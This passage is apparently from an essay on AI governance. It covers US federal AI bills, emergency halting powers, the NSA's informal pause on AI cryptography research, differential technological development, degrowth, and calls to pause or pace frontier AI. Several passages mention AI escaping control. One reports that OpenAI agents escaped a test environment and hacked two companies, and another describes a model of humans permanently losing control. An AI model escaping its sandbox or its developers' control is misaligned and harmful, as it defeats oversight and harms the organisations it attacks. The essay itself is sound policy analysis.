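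US federal policy was for a long time closer to what Sears would have predicted. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration concentrated on winning a race with China and removing regulations that might slow it down. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities. Officials had dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks for months. They changed their minds because of a threat to computer systems rather than the older argument about extinction.

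*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills that Congress was considering by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow.

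Governments already decide which medicines companies may sell, so a power to block a product isn't in itself an emergency power. The SAFE AI Act's provision for emergency halting orders comes closest to one. The Commerce Secretary could issue these orders almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government would have its strongest power without most of the system meant to guide it.

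Emergency powers are harder to abuse when the government can use them only above a definite threshold, because a court can check whether an order meets it. Anthropic has pitched Congress a draft bill with such a threshold, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in a narrow threshold, and a danger that builds up gradually might never count as "imminent".

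A clearer example of the stomp reflex is what the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for code-breaking and communications security, reportedly did without any new law. AI companies had told the government that mathematics that could weaken encryption was advancing faster than expected. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency asked the two companies to stop this research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Both companies and Google paused such work, according to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), which repeats a Reuters report. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking research, see important findings first and limit what commercial users could do.

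In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", but thinks the government's handling of encryption looks smart and proactive.

He may be right about the decision. If a company finds a weakness in the codes that protect banks and hospitals, publishing it at once would help criminals. The NSA also made a request, not an order, though a company might hesitate to refuse a government that can hold back its next model. The problem is that the public learned about the arrangement from journalists. Officials could have kept the mathematics secret while publishing the rules they applied, how many models they had held back and who could overrule them.

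This episode only partly supports Cremer and Kemp. It suggests that security agencies will informally take control of AI research when they are frightened enough, but these agencies feared for the security of encryption and feared that China would steal the work. They don't seem to have needed talk of human extinction to act. Sears's distinction between protecting the nation and protecting humankind explains the case better.

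### Emergency rule and accountable regulation

The three approaches differ less in how strict they are than in who makes the rules and who can check them.

| | State AI laws | Bills in Congress | The NSA's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule | State legislatures | Congress, if it passes one | The agency |
| What leads to action | Breaking a published rule | A finding that a model is dangerous | The agency's own judgment |
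| What the government can do | Impose fines | Block a model | Ask companies to stop research |
| How the public finds out | Published laws and safety plans | Published bills and debates | News reports |

Time limits and appeals matter as much as anything in the table. The chapter *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* points out that emergency provisions paradoxically suspend the constitutional order for a time in order to restore it. To limit misuse, they usually include some way of monitoring the government. An order halting an AI model could work similarly. It might lapse after 30 days unless the regulator showed a court, in private if necessary, that the danger was real. Any lasting restriction would need a vote in the legislature, because even a permanent danger can't justify indefinite emergency powers.

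These safeguards take time, and a pathogen or an escaped AI system may cause harm before a court can rule. But a government without a law ready will improvise, probably in secret. Bostrom similarly argues that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a crisis. The argument is more convincing for licensing AI models, because a government can hold an unused power to block a model without making anyone wear a camera.

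## Building protective technology or holding technology back

The founders of existential-risk studies recommended differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. They hoped this would make government decisions about when to block a dangerous technology less important. To guard against engineered pathogens, for example, governments would pay for better vaccines and disease detection now, and discourage research that makes viruses easier to engineer.

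Bostrom starts from the conjecture that people will eventually acquire every important basic capability unless technological development stops altogether. He calls this the Technological Completion Conjecture. Others in the field argue that if a technology gives armies or companies a large competitive advantage, somebody will probably build it, and those who refuse will fall behind. A country that gives up the technology only delays it, but the delay is valuable if a defense is ready by the time someone else builds it.

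### The charge of determinism

Cremer and Kemp see this as technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a path politics can't change. They doubt that anyone can tell years or decades ahead which inventions will be dangerous. They also ask how governments that supposedly can't ban one technology could fine-tune the speed of many connected ones worldwide.

This is a fair question, since slowing a technology takes much the same power as stopping it. But a ban is the most extreme way to slow a technology, so slowing and banning are more alike than Cremer and Kemp suggest. Their better complaint is that the field worked mostly on speeding up protective technology and less on slowing dangerous technology. In *The Precipice*, Ord considered AI the largest risk and accepted that slowing it could help, but he recommended research on building it safely rather than a delay.

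Cremer and Kemp suspect that existential-risk researchers are unwilling to stop AI because their utopia depends on it. They point out that these researchers are often willing to stop dangerous biological research, such as "gain-of-function" experiments, which can make a pathogen more infectious or deadly to study it. Those experiments aren't necessary for a posthuman future. A more charitable explanation for the difference is that few people make money from the experiments, while many companies and governments compete over AI.

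Cremer and Kemp's main example of successful restraint is weather control. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon season to disrupt its enemy's supply lines. A 1976 convention banned the hostile use of weather control, and Cremer and Kemp say this seems to have curtailed further research. But the convention did not ban research, and armies may have lost interest for other reasons, for instance because rain is hard to use as a weapon. A technology that people still badly want would therefore be a better test of restraint.

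Their other examples are about how people come to adopt a technology. Early factory owners chose coal-fired steam engines over water mills, which were more efficient and reliable, because they could put the engines in cities full of desperate workers. So people don't always adopt the most efficient technology. But nobody in this example gave up a dangerous technology, and the owners were seeking profit, which is also a common explanation of the race to build AI.

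Genetics offers a better case. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, describes how Paul Berg and other biologists in the early 1970s asked colleagues to "voluntarily defer" some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. No harm had occurred, but nobody could rule it out. As far as anyone can tell, scientists complied. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match precautions to the danger of each experiment. Their guidelines became the basis for regulation in the United States and elsewhere.

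Asilomar is evidence that a small profession can stop for a while to work out precautions, but not that the world can give up a technology, because most of the research went ahead afterwards. About 150 molecular biologists and one bioethicist attended, and the agenda left out biological warfare. The Montreal Protocol is a stronger precedent for lasting restraint, since companies were still selling the chemicals it phased out.

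Sundaram also argues that there are options besides strict control from above and leaving scientists alone, because funders, universities, professional bodies and scientists' training all steer research. If that is right, determinism is false even where a ban would fail.

### Degrowth and a halt to innovation

Some critics want to hold back much more than a few dangerous technologies. Degrowth is the proposal that societies, especially rich ones, deliberately produce and consume less, mainly to stay within ecological limits. Torres has called for an end to economic growth and, in a passage that Brennan quotes, for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Torres thinks a global catastrophe is otherwise almost certain. People will need advanced technology to escape the Earth before the sun sterilizes it in about a billion years, but Torres expects technology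 to kill us long before then.

In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Torres praises no particular economic program but recalls a narrower proposal, made by the technologist Bill Joy in 2000, for broad moratoria on whole fields of emerging technology. Such moratoria differ a good deal from ending economic growth, since a country could ban research on superintelligence while its economy kept growing, or stop growing and still invent better medicines.

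Brennan answers the broadest version of the critique by pointing to child mortality. For most of human history, only half of children lived to 15, and now 96% do. Before the Industrial Revolution, nearly everyone lived in what we would now call extreme poverty. Brennan adds that many disabled people and premature babies would die if we gave up all attempts to control nature.

These numbers measure what earlier innovation and growth achieved, not the effects of a halt. If invention stopped tomorrow, hospitals would still have today's vaccines and ventilators, but people would miss out on undiscovered treatments and on further advances in technologies such as solar panels, which Brennan notes have improved greatly since Torres called for a halt in 2021. Ending growth would do more immediate harm in countries where families can't afford medicines that already exist. Limiting degrowth to rich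 countries would avoid part of this problem, though poorer countries that export to them would lose income. Brennan allows that Torres may mean only that we should avoid unusually dangerous technologies, which is close to Bostrom's own view.

Another argument against halting technology is that we need it to survive natural hazards. Ord writes that giving up further technological progress would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody has ruled out protecting ourselves with current technology and more money, or developing defenses against asteroids and volcanoes without developing all other technology.

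The field's own figures support the critics over short periods. Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess of at most 0.05% per century for extinction from natural causes. At that rate humanity would last 200,000 years on average. Ord's estimate for all existential risk this century, one in six, is over 300 times as high. The natural estimate is based on the assumption that we are as vulnerable as people were in the Stone Age, but we may be more or less so. Still, the risk from natural hazards is a poor reason to reject a fifty-year pause in technology, though it is a good reason not to stop forever.

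A halt would also leave existing dangers in place. Countries that stopped inventing things would still have nuclear weapons and might never find a way to make them less dangerous.

### Could faster growth be safer?

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) turn this point into an economic model. They first suppose that the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. If the world kept returning to 1924, each year might be safer than today, but people would relive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century each time, and one would eventually end in catastrophe. With faster technological progress, people would spend fewer years in such a dangerous period.

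The fuller model adds a government that can buy safety. In it,

yearly risk = k × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy, and k is a constant. The exponents α and β set how strongly risk responds to technology and to consumption. Better technology raises the risk, while giving up some consumption for safety lowers it. A poor society gives up nothing, but it spends more on safety as it gets richer, as in Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

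In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, faster growth can increase the risk of catastrophe now but slightly reduce it in total. The risk today is about 0.1% a year and keeps rising for roughly another 25 years, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, the yearly risk would immediately rise to about 0.12%, but humanity would skip a decade that carried a 1.1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of long-run survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

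The result depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The danger comes from having technologies, not from inventing them | Faster growth may make no difference or increase the risk |
| Safety spending can more than offset the danger from new technology (β > α) | Catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to zero |
| Extra consumption loses its value quickly as people get richer | Catastrophe is certain in the long run |
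| Governments balance safety and consumption well | Faster growth may increase the total risk |
| All technologies speed up together | The result doesn't apply |

The first assumption is doubtful for AI. If each new invention carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a draw from Bostrom's urn, inventing faster doesn't change the total risk unless policy changes in response, but stopping reduces it. The assumption about governments is doubtful for nearly every technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that current policy is far from the best. A commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, no matter how rich they are.

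*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who chooses whether to have transformative AI when the risk of extinction grows with consumption and nobody can pay to reduce it. If extra consumption loses its value quickly, the planner tolerates very little risk, however much growth AI would bring. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hopeful result depends on the same attitude to consumption, but in their model people can pay for safety. People with this attitude care more about safety as they get richer, so they will pay for it if possible and otherwise refuse the technology.

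In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is a serious objection to degrowth as a way to prevent extinction, but not to banning a single dangerous technology. They say their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies.

### Calls to pause or pace AI

Cremer and Kemp made their charge in 2021, before many people had seriously proposed stopping AI. The field's actions since then are better evidence than guesses about its motives. In 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause. According to the text on Longterm Wiki, the letter's signers asked whether we should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also wanted to keep such decisions away from "unelected tech leaders",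 a position Cremer and Kemp could have taken.

Many specialists also accepted restraint under certain conditions. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for how AI developers could stop together, cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

In October 2025, the signers of a statement on superintelligence went further and called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. The ban has no fixed end date, so it would be permanent if the public never gave that support.

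In July 2026, AI company employees used an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signers included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

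A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the incident forced the company to pause its own training. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would gain from cooperating, but each has a reason not to. If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, development is hard for one company to stop but not inevitable, because governments can change the incentives.

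In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and other major developers backed the call (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). The lawmakers behind three state AI laws also urged the companies to coordinate, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a race for market share is dangerous but asked whether the industry should police itself, especially when Amodei's company was winning.

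In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace development generally. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for now and delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

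Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Cremer and Kemp had asked which of the two the field really believed, and he believes both. He fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, expects large benefits in medicine and poverty reduction, and thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But the company would be judging its own product, and would lose a great deal of money by stopping.

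Not everyone who worries about extinction accepts this position. Yudkowsky has called for an indefinite pause because, as Brennan explains, he thinks nobody yet knows how to build an artificial general intelligence that won't wipe out humanity.

### What a delay is for

Developing AI more slowly doesn't automatically make it safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of running existing ones. Spreading the same progress over more months leaves the danger from training unchanged and adds to the danger from running existing models. The extra time helps only if safety researchers learn enough from it, and nobody has measured how much they learn per month.

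Gan models the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that beats the top human experts at nearly everything. In the model, if there are no restrictions, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. These figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways to pace AI, not measurements.

In Gan's main alternative, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops its models at the original speed. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late needs only one-eighth of it for development, instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than the scenario assumes. Few companies would do this voluntarily, because customers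 lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years and all of the value they would have received in the first two.

But a regulator might want to keep the risk near 1% a month and delay progress by no more than a year, so that a rival can't catch up. Gan calculates that no policy can meet both goals if safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the scenario.

Gan's alternative is both a pause and a case of differential technological development, because safety knowledge comes before stronger models. It mostly removes the old dispute between building defenses and holding technology back, since defenses take time to build and someone has to hold the technology back in the meantime.

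The charge that the field as a whole refuses restraint is therefore out of date. It was already too broad in 2021 when applied to biology, and it doesn't fit Yudkowsky or the Future of Life Institute. It still partly fits Amodei, who accepts limits on speed but rejects a general pause.

Torres now makes a different complaint, that AI safety as its founders conceived it still aims at a posthuman utopia through "aligned" superintelligence. Gan uses "alignment" to mean only making models pursue the goals their developers intend, which a researcher can work on without wanting posthumans. The complaint fits Bostrom and Ord better. Bostrom counts permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, and Ord lists a world that completely renounces further technological progress among his "desired dystopias". Both could support a long pause, but not a permanent one. Someone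 who never wants superintelligence built could sign the 2025 statement alongside someone who hopes to build it in fifty years, and they would disagree only when the time came to lift the ban.
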